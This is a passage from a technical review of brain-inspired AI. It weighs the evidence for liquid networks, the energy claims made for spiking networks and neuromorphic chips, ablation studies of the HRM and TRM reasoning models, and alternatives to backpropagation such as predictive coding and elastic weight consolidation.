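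These convolution layers contain no differential equation, time constant or gradually decaying state. The input controls how strongly signals pass through them, as in a liquid neuron, but this is also true of an LSTM's gates. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* describes LFM2 as scaling "liquid-inspired architectures" to billions of parameters. That may fairly describe the company's history, but it is misleading about how the models work, and their success is not evidence that worm-inspired neurons are effective.

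The search is evidence against using liquid units for this purpose. Liquid AI had strong commercial reasons to announce that its founders' invention performed best, and few teams know better how to make liquid units run well. Adding state-space layers, linear attention (a form of attention that needs less computation) or more convolutions to the chosen design didn't improve its overall quality within the same limits, and usually made it slower or increased its memory use.

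Liquid AI doesn't report a separate result for the CfC, so it could have lost on quality, speed or both. Speed alone could have ruled it out, because a CfC calculates each state from the previous one through nonlinear functions and so has to process a prompt one token at a time, while a convolution can process many tokens at once. Current processors and software are also better suited to convolutions and attention, so different hardware might change the ranking. The quality tests were internal, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

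The finished models are fast, but not always the fastest. On a Galaxy S25 phone, the 1.2-billion-parameter model processed a prompt of about 1,000 tokens at 335 tokens per second. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B ran at 229 and Alibaba's larger Qwen3 1.7B at 140, but Google's Gemma 3 1B reached 377. The models differ in size and design, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of the convolutions.

Language is also an unfavourable test for a liquid neuron, because tokens have an order but no irregular gaps in time. In 2022 Hasani and colleagues recommended transformers for language when data and computing power are plentiful. They expected CfCs to be useful for irregular data, for systems that people need to interpret, and for small devices where efficiency matters. LFM2 is a counterexample to the expectation about small devices, at least for language. A similar search on irregular medical records or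 robot control, with well-tuned LSTMs and transformers among the candidates, would test liquid networks where they are most likely to win.

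## Energy and speed of spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

Spiking networks keep the spikes of biological neurons, whereas liquid networks keep only the gradual voltage changes. Supporters' main claim for spiking networks is that the spikes save energy. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites energy reductions of up to a thousandfold compared with conventional networks. But many such figures are estimates based on counting operations, and the saving depends heavily on which conventional network is the baseline.

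### One neuron, step by step

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, as the fly-brain model by Shiu's team does. A computer usually updates it in discrete time steps:

v(t) = βv(t − 1) + I(t)

Here v is the neuron's voltage, I is the weighted sum of the spikes that have just arrived, and β is the fraction of the voltage that survives from one step to the next. If v reaches a threshold θ, the neuron sends a spike and its voltage drops by θ. With β = 0.5 and θ = 1, a neuron that receives three inputs of 0.6 and then nothing behaves like this:

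| Step | Input | Voltage | Spike? | Voltage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | No | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.05 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.025 | No | 0.025 |

If the same inputs arrived only every second step, the voltage would peak at 0.6, then 0.75, then 0.79, with later peaks approaching 0.8, so the neuron would never fire. The leak makes the neuron sensitive to inputs that arrive close together.

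### Why spikes are hard to train

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in that weight would change the output. Raising each input in the table from 0.6 to 0.61 still produces one spike at step 3, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for adjusting the weight. The output changes only in jumps, when the voltage crosses the threshold.

A surrogate gradient gets round this by using a smooth curve in place of the jump, but only while the computer calculates the gradient. The neuron itself still sends ordinary spikes. One common choice for the slope is

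1 / (1 + k|v − θ|)²

With k = 10, the slope is 0.25 at step 2, when the voltage is 0.9, and less than 0.01 at step 4. Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that are close to firing. The exact curve is somewhat arbitrary. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) found that different surrogates ranked the layers' sensitivity to reduced precision in nearly the same order, which suggests that the choice matters little, at least for that purpose.

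Training also takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store the network's state at every time step. Networks of more realistic neurons used to be far too slow to train. *BrainFuse* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derived gradients for Hodgkin–Huxley neurons and optimised the code for graphics processors. Training a network of these neurons then took only about 1.6 times as long as training one of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

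The other main method is to train an ordinary network and convert it. Each unit's activity becomes a number of spikes, so a value of 0.6 becomes three spikes in five time steps. A value of 0.65 has to be rounded, since five steps allow only six counts, from zero to five. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared converted networks with ordinary ones whose activities were rounded equally coarsely. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a converted convolutional network called VGG16 scored 82.1% with three time steps, 91.8% with five and 92.9% with eight. Each score was within 0.4 points of the ordinary network's, so conversion itself lost almost no accuracy. But good accuracy took more steps, and every step uses energy.

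### The usual energy estimate

A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron adds the connection's weight instead of multiplying it by an input. If no spike arrives, it can skip the addition. Neuromorphic chips also store weights next to the circuits that use them. Zador and colleagues emphasise this advantage because moving data between memory and processor takes far more energy than the arithmetic.

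The usual estimate counts only the first two savings:

energy ratio = time steps × spike rate × (cost of an addition / cost of a multiply-add)

The spike rate is the average fraction of neurons that fire at each step. *SpikeLogBERT* (2026), which describes a spiking network that sorts computer log messages, uses the standard energy figures of 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-add. With four time steps and a spike rate of 10%, the ratio of the spiking network's energy use to that of an equivalent conventional network is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9/4.6 ≈ 0.08, so the spiking network appears to use about 13 times less energy.

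This formula strongly favours spiking networks. With five steps or fewer, it always gives them the lower energy use, because even if every neuron fired at every step, the ratio would be 5 × 1 × 0.9/4.6 ≈ 0.98. It also uses energy figures for 32-bit arithmetic on 45-nanometre chips, which are many generations old. Engineers who want to save energy usually run ordinary networks at 8 bits or fewer, where multiplication uses much less energy.

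*Efficient and Robust Spiking Neural Networks for sEMG-Based Muscle Fatigue Detection* (2026) estimates that its spiking networks, which detect muscle fatigue from electrical signals, used 1.9 to 5.1 times less energy than a small ordinary network. Reducing the spiking networks' numerical precision increased the saving to between 52 and 202 times. Most of that larger saving comes from the lower precision, which the ordinary network could also have used.

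### Adding low precision and memory to the estimate

*STEP* (2025), a set of tests for spiking transformers, repeats the estimate with an ordinary transformer at low precision and includes the energy used to read and write the units' activity. All three versions below have the same number of parameters.

| Transformer | Arithmetic (mJ) | Memory (mJ) | Total (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32-bit | 41.77 | 1.39 | 43.16 |
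| Ordinary, low precision | 16.34 | 0.17 | 16.51 |
| Spiking | 11.57 | 5.59 | 17.16 |

The spiking network uses 2.5 times less energy than the 32-bit transformer but 4% more than the low-precision one. Its arithmetic uses less energy than the low-precision transformer's, but its total is higher because it has to read and update every neuron's voltage at every time step, whereas the transformer writes each activity once.

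This comparison is somewhat unfair to the spiking network, because *STEP* assumes 32-bit voltages for it but much shorter numbers for the low-precision transformer. With 8-bit voltages, memory would use about 1.40 millijoules and the total would fall to 12.97 millijoules, about a fifth less than the transformer's total. Researchers would have to check whether the network stayed accurate at that precision. The ranking depends on details that the usual formula leaves out.

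Yan and colleagues made the most thorough estimate of this kind. They counted the energy used to read weights, update voltages and send signals between a chip's cores, and they compared each spiking network with an ordinary one that could represent the same number of activity levels. Under their typical assumptions, a spiking network with five time steps uses less energy only if its spike rate is below 5.7%.

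Most of this threshold comes from the energy used for communication. Each spike travels as a separate message with its own address, and Yan and colleagues estimate that this takes 3 picojoules per bit, based on figures for Intel's first Loihi chip. Sending a regular stream of numbers takes 0.25 picojoules per bit on a circuit they measured themselves. The matching ordinary network sends one 3-bit number per connection, which takes 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 picojoules. Over five steps, a spiking network with spike rate r uses 5 × r × 3 = 15r picojoules per connection. The two are equal when r is 5%, and the other uses of energy raise the threshold slightly. The addition that a spike triggers takes only 0.05 picojoules, compared with 3 picojoules to deliver the spike.

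Yan and colleagues then measured spike rates in real networks and put them into the model. They tested VGG16 in 12 cases, using three to eight time steps on each of two sets of photographs. Spiking used less energy in only one case, the three-step network that scored 82%, and the saving was 1.3%. With five steps, spiking used 41% more energy on one dataset and 64% more on the other.

Transformers did worse because 30 to 43% of their neurons fired at each step on a sentence-sentiment test. At such high rates, sending a bit at every step takes less energy than sending a signal only when a neuron fires. The spiking network then represents a value by its number of spikes, so it needs 15 bits for values up to 15, while an ordinary network using binary needs 4. The spiking network should therefore use about 15/4 = 3.75 times as much energy. For a spiking version of Meta's language model Llama-2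 7B, the full calculation gave 3.79.

Yan and colleagues calculated these results from equations rather than measuring them on a chip, and the results depend on how much more energy a separate message uses than regular traffic. The main analysis assumed 12 times as much per bit. When they lowered the ratio to 4, spiking used less energy in 11 of the 12 VGG16 cases, and at equal energy per bit it did so in all 12. At a ratio of 64 it did so in none. Changing the energy of messages or regular traffic by half moved the 5.7% threshold to between 3.4% and 10.8%. A chip designer could therefore make spiking networks competitive by reducing the energy each message uses.

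Programmers can also use fewer spikes. In time-to-first-spike coding, each active neuron fires once, and the timing of the spike encodes the value. Yan and colleagues calculated that spiking would use less energy in 7 of the 12 cases with this code, although they worked from recorded activity and didn't run networks that used it.

### Estimates that favour spiking

Spiking networks still use less energy in some estimates that include memory. *Joint A-SNN* (2023) found that its spiking network moved slightly more data than the ordinary version but used less energy overall. But the paper used the standard 4.6-picojoule figure for the ordinary network's arithmetic, so its comparison is still open to the objection about low precision.

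The 2026 results from *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* are harder to dismiss because they come from simulations of two comparable specialised chips, SparTen for ordinary networks and LoAS for spiking ones. The chips have similar processing circuits and the same clock speed, and both skip calculations with zeros. Across two image classifiers, the spiking versions used 4.3 to 4.5 times less energy than the ordinary ones with four time steps, and 2.6 to 2.7 times less with 16.

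LoAS reduces the energy needed to move spikes, so this result agrees in direction with what Yan and colleagues found when they lowered the energy per message, but the saving is much larger than any in their analysis. Part of it may come from comparing a 2024 chip, LoAS, with one from 2019, SparTen. *Sustainable AI* (2025) argues that a meaningful comparison needs an ordinary network optimised as it would be in practice, including by reusing data already close to the processor. Comparing LoAS with a newer chip for ordinary networks would be a stricter test.

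In *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs*, Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026) compared the energy that ordinary and spiking networks need for the same expressive power. They measured expressive power by the number of regions into which a network can divide its possible inputs. An ordinary network with L layers of w units can create at most 2^(Lw) regions, and a spiking network with one layer of w neurons and T time steps can create at most 2^(Tw). They concluded that, by this measure, ordinary networks are more energy-efficient only in specific circumstances.

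The conclusion depends on networks reaching those maximums. When the team counted regions in small, randomly initialised networks, the number grew significantly faster with width in ordinary networks than in spiking ones. The measure also counts all regions equally, even though a spiking network gives a single answer throughout a region and an ordinary network's answer can vary within one.

### Spiking language models

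Language is a demanding test because the networks are large and many of their neurons are active. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 1.3 billion parameters and argues that the savings from sparse spikes would be hard to match with low-precision networks. Yan and colleagues tested a similar claim on VGG16 by comparing a spiking network with an ordinary one that processes its numbers one bit at a time and skips the zeros. Across twelve cases, the spiking network used marginally less energy in one, 4% more in another, and 28 to 132% more in the other ten, so ordinary networks can evidently exploit this kind of sparsity too.

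*Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) limits each neuron to one spike, the lowest limit that still lets it fire. The paper doesn't claim that its models use less energy overall than ordinary networks, because they didn't run on neuromorphic hardware and digital chips also spend energy on silent neurons. It adds that on standard graphics processors, spiking networks often run more slowly and use more energy than ordinary ones.

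The best-known large example is SpikingBrain, which a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The group reported that the smaller model began answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than a comparable transformer. The models ran on graphics processors, and the speedup came from a form of attention whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. Models without spikes can also use this form of attention. The group used operation counts to estimate how much energy the spikes would save.

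### Running connectomes on Loihi 2

Neuromorphic chips should be better suited to simulating a nervous system than to running a language model, because a nervous system has irregular connections, few of its neurons are active at once, and the researcher wants spikes anyway. Loihi 2, Intel's current research chip, has 128 cores, each with its own memory, that exchange spikes.

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* describes how a team at Sandia National Laboratories fitted the model by Shiu's group onto 12 Loihi 2 chips. The hardest part was memory, because each core can store only a limited number of connections. Most of the fly's 140,000 neurons have a modest number, but one receives input from more than 10,000 others. The team merged all the synapses between a pair of neurons into a single connection, compressed the lists of connections and divided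 the neurons unevenly among the cores. They also capped the weights of 1,091 of the strongest connections, which exceeded the chip's range. Simulated firing rates mostly matched those of the original model, with small differences that the team traced to these approximations.

The table gives the time that the chips and Brian 2, a standard simulator running on conventional hardware, each took to simulate one second of brain activity.

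| Average firing rate | Brian 2 (s) | Loihi 2 (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 spikes per second (sugar test) | 4.42 | 0.054 | 82× |
| 0.5 | 10.13 | 0.189 | 54× |
| 5 | 10.66 | 0.948 | 11× |
| 40 | 13.99 | 5.793 | 2.4× |

Brian 2 took about as long at every level of brain activity, while Loihi 2 slowed down as the number of spikes rose, which is direct evidence that the chip runs faster when there are fewer spikes. The team also reports a speed-up of about 350 times on the sugar test, but with the chip using time steps ten times as long. A second conventional simulator, spread over eight processes, took 2.66 seconds on the same test, which reduces the chip's advantage from 82 times to 49. A simulator optimised for graphics processors might reduce it further. The comparison covers only speed, and twelve chips could finish sooner without saving energy in the same proportion.

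Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) measured energy use in *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*. They ran an OpenWorm model of all 302 of the worm's neurons on a single Loihi 2 chip and stimulated two touch neurons in the tail for 0.3 seconds of simulated time. For comparison, they ran the model in NEURON, a simulator for detailed neuron models, on an Nvidia Jetson, a small low-power computer with a graphics processor.

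| | Loihi 2 | Jetson |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 0.026 s | 31.2 s |
| Average power | 0.51 W | 0.92 W |
| Energy | 0.013 J | 28.5 J |

Loihi 2 used about 2,200 times less energy than the Jetson, almost entirely because it ran 1,211 times faster. Its power was only 1.8 times lower. The energy measurement favoured the Jetson, because the team subtracted the Jetson's idle power but counted all of Loihi's.

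But the baseline is very weak. The Jetson took 12.5 seconds to simulate just the two touch neurons with no connections between them. That is 0.8 milliseconds per time step, so the software must have spent most of its time on overhead. Simulating the full model's 302 neurons and 3,119 connections for 15,000 time steps takes about 51 million updates, which a simple program on one ordinary processor core should finish in well under a second. Such a program would be a fairer baseline because it would use simplified neurons and synapses, as Loihi 2 did, instead of the ones in the NEURON model.

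The experiment is also weak evidence that the chip reproduced the worm's circuit. Only the two stimulated neurons fired, so comparing spikes gave the same result with or without the connectome. Across the active neurons, the correlation between voltages on the two platforms was 0.43. Few of the worm's real neurons appear to spike, so the fly suits this hardware better.

Neuromorphic chips can also run more detailed neuron models. Chen and colleagues simulated about 38,000 Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with 100 million synapses on one chip at 1.98 watts, though the energy used also depends on how long the simulation takes.

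### Ordinary networks on brain-inspired chips

Several results often credited to neuromorphic computing don't involve spikes. IBM's NorthPole keeps all of a network's weights in memory on the chip, next to the circuits that use them, but runs ordinary low-precision networks. Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported in 2023 that, when running the standard image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it classified 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with similar 12-nanometre technology. Whether NorthPole counts as neuromorphic depends on the definition, because it places memory beside computation but doesn't use spikes to trigger its work. Its efficiency is evidence for placing memory this way and for using low precision.

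Intel's Hala Point combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and holds up to 1.15 billion neurons. In 2024 Intel announced that the system could perform 15 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt while processing inputs one at a time. The test used an artificial network fed with random noise, so there was no accuracy to compare.

Processing one input at a time matters because graphics processors work most efficiently on batches, in which they fetch each weight once and use it for many inputs. In Yan and colleagues' model, a spiking network with four time steps and a 10% spike rate broke even on a single input if its signals travelled an average of 0.46 steps between cores. On a batch of 64, it broke even at only 0.05 steps. Neuromorphic chips therefore have better prospects in small devices such as robots and hearing aids, which have to respond to each input as it comes, than in data centres, which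 can often wait to fill a batch.

Researchers have also tried language models on neuromorphic chips, mostly without binary spikes. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a model with 370 million parameters for Loihi 2. Nearly all its weights are −1, 0 or 1, so it needs additions instead of multiplications. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy, but called the results preliminary. On SpiNNaker2, a chip with 152 small conventional processors, Khaleelulla Nazeer and colleagues ran a recurrent network whose units send a number only when their activity crosses a threshold. It matched an LSTM at predicting text, though LSTMs do this much less well than current language models.

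Companies including BrainChip, SynSense and Innatera sell small event-driven chips, mainly for sensors that watch or listen continuously. The chips suit this use because a quiet room or an empty corridor produces few events. Their advertised figures are hard to compare because each company chooses its own task and baseline. NeuroBench, which a large group of academic and industrial researchers published in 2025, provides common tasks and rules for measuring accuracy, operations, speed and energy. It separates tests of algorithms from tests of complete systems, so that a low operation count isn't mistaken for low energy use.

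To isolate the effect of spikes, researchers can run spiking and ordinary networks on the same chip and make them equally sparse. Yingfu Xu and colleagues did this with networks that estimate motion from an event camera. The two networks had similar accuracy, and about 5% of units were active in each. The spiking network took about 62% as long as the ordinary one and used about 75% as much energy. Its activity was concentrated at fewer positions in the image, so the chip had to fetch fewer stored voltages from memory.

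## Ablation tests of brain-inspired reasoning models and learning rules

Designers can also borrow a general idea about how the brain organises its work, without copying its wiring or spikes. The best-known recent example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in June 2025. It solves puzzles with two modules that run at different speeds, an arrangement modelled on the cortex. HRM outscored several leading language models despite being tiny, so other researchers soon removed or replaced its parts to see which ones mattered.

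### Two modules at two speeds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, start from three observations about the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than lower areas do, different levels work at different rhythms, and feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly. HRM imitates this with two small transformers of four layers each. Let x be the puzzle, z the state of the fast module and y the state of the slow one. The fast module updates twice for each update of the slow module:

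z ← f(z, y, x), twice

y ← g(y, z), once

After two such cycles, the program reads a proposed answer from y. It keeps both states and repeats the procedure for up to 16 rounds so that the network can improve its answer. During training, it adjusts the weights after every round.

Wang and colleagues interpret the slow module as planning and the fast one as filling in details. They argue that an ordinary recurrent network settles too early and stops making progress, whereas each slow update in HRM starts the fast module on a new computation. HRM reasons in its internal states instead of writing out its steps, which affects how well people can monitor its reasoning.

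The main test was ARC-AGI. Each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. HRM, which has 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts per task, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. HRM scored 5.0% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to the cortex. They measured how many independent directions a module's activity varies in, using the participation ratio:

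(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity in one direction. If the activity varies equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. After training on Sudoku, the slow module had a ratio of 90.0, about three times the fast module's 30.2. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in high areas as in low ones. An untrained HRM showed no such difference between its modules.

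Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The slow state has to hold the answer, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and this alone could make its activity vary in many directions, without any deeper similarity to the cortex.

### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden tasks and then did a series of ablations. According to *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. A somewhat lower score than on the public tasks was expected, but the ARC-AGI-1 score could have fallen to 10% or less if HRM had overfitted to those tasks.

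The researchers replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of training unchanged. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task. HRM did more computation per answer, which may explain part of its remaining lead. When the networks had only one round and couldn't refine their answers, they performed equally well.

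Refinement mattered much more. Adding a second round of refinement raised HRM's score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

These results explain why the original comparison was misleading. Wang and colleagues had reported that HRM scored nearly twice as high as an ordinary transformer, which reached 21%. But HRM differed from the transformer in its variable number of refinement rounds as well as its two modules, so the comparison couldn't show which caused the higher score.

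ARC Prize also varied the training data. HRM trains on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks, but not on the test answers. When the researchers trained it on those 400 tasks alone, it still scored 31%, compared with the 41% that Sapient had claimed for training on 960 tasks. HRM had therefore learned mostly from the tasks it would be tested on, and only a little from other tasks.

This is partly because HRM receives the new grid and a code for the task, but not the task's example pairs. It has to learn what each code means during training, so it can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on. A language model can instead read the examples in its prompt.

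In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The simplified version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Ge and Poggio's group also studies the brain, so they had no obvious reason to dismiss a biological explanation.

### A simpler model with higher scores

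In *Less is More* (2025), Samsung researcher Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau kept the refinement loop but dropped the biological explanation. She describes y as the current answer and z as the working that led to it. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) updates both with one two-layer network. It scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, lists *Less is More* as the winner of the top paper award.

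On this benchmark, TRM's percentage saving in parameters over HRM is smaller than the published counts suggest. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, point out that these counts leave out the trained table of task codes, which has about 449 million parameters in both models. With the table included, HRM has 476 million parameters and TRM has 456 million, a difference of 4%. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) attributes a substantial part of TRM's score to a voting procedure, which HRM also uses. The program solves up to 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, such as ones with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, and submits the most common answers.

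The Sudoku comparison is clearer because neither model needs a large table of codes for it. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on 1,000 very hard puzzles and shuffled copies of them, then tested it on about 423,000 others.

| Model | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for y and z | 82.4% |
| TRM with four layers and fewer updates | 79.5% |
| TRM with seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
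| TRM with one state | 71.9% |

Using separate networks, as HRM does, lowered accuracy by 5 points and doubled the number of parameters. Using a single state lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, which Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes to the network having to store its answer and its intermediate reasoning in the same place. This would explain, without reference to the cortex, why two states work well.

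### Whether different speeds help

Later studies agree that HRM's two separate networks are unnecessary, but some suggest that different speeds are useful. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and separate networks with the same total number of parameters. Sharing worked better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, separate networks were slightly better on two other tasks, and the two designs were nearly equal on arithmetic. The best model used a shared network and reached 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but it still had a fast state and a slow one, so it doesn't show that the speeds are irrelevant.

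Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested the speeds more directly. They merged the two states into one, but let different parts of it change at different rates. In simplified form, each part s follows

s ← (1 − a)s + a·f(s + x)

where f stands for the network's output. The rate a ranges from 1, which replaces the old value completely, to 1/49, which moves it only about 2% of the way to the new one. The program reads the answer from the slower half of the state.

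This model solved 91.2% of the Sudokus at the end of training, compared with 88.3% for a carefully tuned TRM at its best point. Replacing its range of speeds with one shared rate of 1/7 lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, to 81.9%. Without averaging, the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of the test puzzles, so slow averaging seems to help mainly by preventing the network from memorising its training data. Earlier recurrent networks, including the Clockwork RNN of 2014, also used several speeds.

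Some evidence also comes from language. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compared a network that repeats one block uniformly with one that has fast and slow parts. The uniform network's loss stayed at about 7.6, equivalent to choosing among 2,000 equally likely tokens. The two-speed network reached 4.18, equivalent to about 65 tokens. The uniform network did so badly that it may have failed to train properly. An ordinary transformer also beat the two-speed network when Han used the same settings for both.

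HRM is an example of how a biological idea can lead to a useful method without being the reason it works. Wang and colleagues drew on ideas about the cortex to build a small, effective model, and its use of different speeds may help. But the planner and worker modules that gave the model its name contributed little. Wang and colleagues also justified adjusting the weights after every round by citing evidence that brain rhythms control when learning occurs. Repeated refinement mattered most on ARC-AGI, but the Universal Transformer, an earlier engineering design, already used a similar loop.

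### Comparison with frontier models in 2026

HRM and TRM score far below today's largest models on ARC-AGI-1. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that compares AI prices, lists eight commercial models with scores between 97.5% and 98.5%, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARC Prize uses hidden tasks to verify scores, so HRM's 32% is a fairer comparison with these models than its 40.3%. Even in October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's table included a system based on the language model Grok 4 that scored 79.6%.

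The small models still achieve a lot with little training data. HRM trains from random weights on examples from 960 tasks, while commercial models first train on enormous amounts of text, which may include ARC puzzles. In the comparison by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, their 13.6-million-parameter model scored 59.5%, while Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model that they didn't train on the tasks, scored 36.3%.

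Small models aren't necessarily cheaper to use, though. HRM cost $1.48 per task in ARC Prize's test because it had to train for the tasks as well as answer them. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $0.52 per task in its verified ARC Prize result, not including what Google spent training it.

### Learning without backpropagation

Wang and colleagues also claimed that HRM learns in a more brain-like way than most recurrent networks. They send the error back only through the last update of each module, rather than through every update. This saves memory, and they argue that a brain could plausibly do something similar. The mathematical justification assumes that the network's states have settled.

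This shortcut lowered accuracy on Sudoku from 87.4% to 56.5% when Jolicoeur-Martineau used it in TRM. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM's states don't always settle as the theory requires, and that they can settle on a wrong answer. HRM can fail on a Sudoku with only one empty cell. However, sending the error further back isn't always better. On arithmetic puzzles with unfamiliar targets, Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 71.2% with one choice of updates and 17.9% with another, though both sent the error through the same number of updates.

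Even HRM's shortcut uses backpropagation inside each module. Other researchers have tried to replace backpropagation altogether with rules that use only information available near each connection. In predictive coding, every layer tries to predict the activity of the next. Let xₗ be the activity of layer l, Wₗ the weights leading into it and f a nonlinear function. The prediction error is

εₗ = xₗ − Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁)

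During training, the program fixes the first layer at the input and the last at the desired output. The layers in between adjust their activity until the total squared error stops falling. The weights then change by

ΔWₗ = η εₗ f(xₗ₋₁)ᵀ

where η is the learning rate. In other words, each weight changes in proportion to the error of the receiving unit multiplied by the signal from the sending unit. Both are available at the connection itself.

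This rule can approximate backpropagation because of how the errors settle. A hidden layer stops changing when

εₗ = f′(xₗ) · Wₗ₊₁ᵀ εₗ₊₁

where f′ is the slope of f. Backpropagation uses the same equation to calculate each layer's error from the one after it. The results differ because, in predictive coding, the hidden activity has moved away from the values that the input alone would produce.

Suppose a chain of three linear units has both weights equal to 1, an input of 1 and a target output of 1.2. Without the target, the hidden unit and the output would both be 1, so backpropagation assigns each an error of 0.2. In predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at 1.1, halfway between the input and the target, and both errors are 0.1. The weights therefore change in the right direction, but by about half as much. If the target's influence is a hundred times weaker, the hidden unit barely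 moves, and the errors come within about 1% of backpropagation's for an equally weakened target. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz established this connection between predictive coding and backpropagation in 2017.

Predictive coding isn't fully realistic either. The standard version sends errors backwards through the same weights that carry predictions forwards, but a brain would probably need two sets of synapses with matching strengths. Predictive coding is also slower on ordinary computers, because the activity has to settle before each weight update.

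Two other methods avoid a separate backward calculation of errors through the network:

- Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, lets a network settle twice, once freely and once with its output pushed slightly towards the target. Each connection changes according to how much the product of its two units' activities differed between the two states. As the push gets smaller, this change approaches the true gradient.
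- Forward-forward, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains each layer separately. The network sees real examples and false ones, such as an image of a 7 labelled as a 3. Each layer learns to respond strongly to the real examples and weakly to the false ones, so no error has to travel back from later layers.

### How far these rules scale

Predictive coding used to fail in very deep networks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) changed how weights and learning rates scale with depth, and trained networks of up to 128 layers. They report competitive accuracy with little tuning, but only on simple classification tasks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), a thesis, describes large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge for predictive coding and similar learning rules, and language models as an even more distant one.

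Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke reported in 2022 that equilibrium propagation matched backpropagation on a reduced version of ImageNet, with images of only 32 by 32 pixels. In Hinton's original experiments on CIFAR-10, the best forward-forward network misclassified about 41% of images, compared with 37% for a similar network trained by backpropagation. Hinton thought forward-forward was unlikely to replace backpropagation where energy use isn't a concern.

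Small accuracy gaps on these tests are weak evidence that the gap would stay small at scale. Backpropagation trains language models with hundreds of billions of parameters, whereas the alternatives have mostly been tested on small images. The alternatives may be more useful on analogue hardware, where a physical circuit could settle quickly by itself and a separate backward pass is awkward to build.

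### Protecting what a network has already learned

Another idea from neuroscience addresses forgetting. When a network trains on a new task, gradient descent can overwrite the weights it needs for an old one. In brains, some synapses become more stable after learning, a process called synaptic consolidation. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind imitated this in 2017 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

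L = L_new + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how important that weight was for the task, and λ sets how strongly important weights are protected. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds 1.25 to the loss if its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 if its importance is 0.1. The network therefore learns the new task mainly by changing weights that mattered little for the old one.

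EWC works well in some settings but usually does worse than replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared methods in 2019 by training networks on the ten handwritten digits, two at a time. EWC scored 98.6% when the network was given the pair each digit came from, but only 20.0% when it had to classify among all ten digits, about the score of a network that can classify only the last pair. On the ten-digit test, a method that replayed artificially generated examples of earlier digits scored 90.8%.

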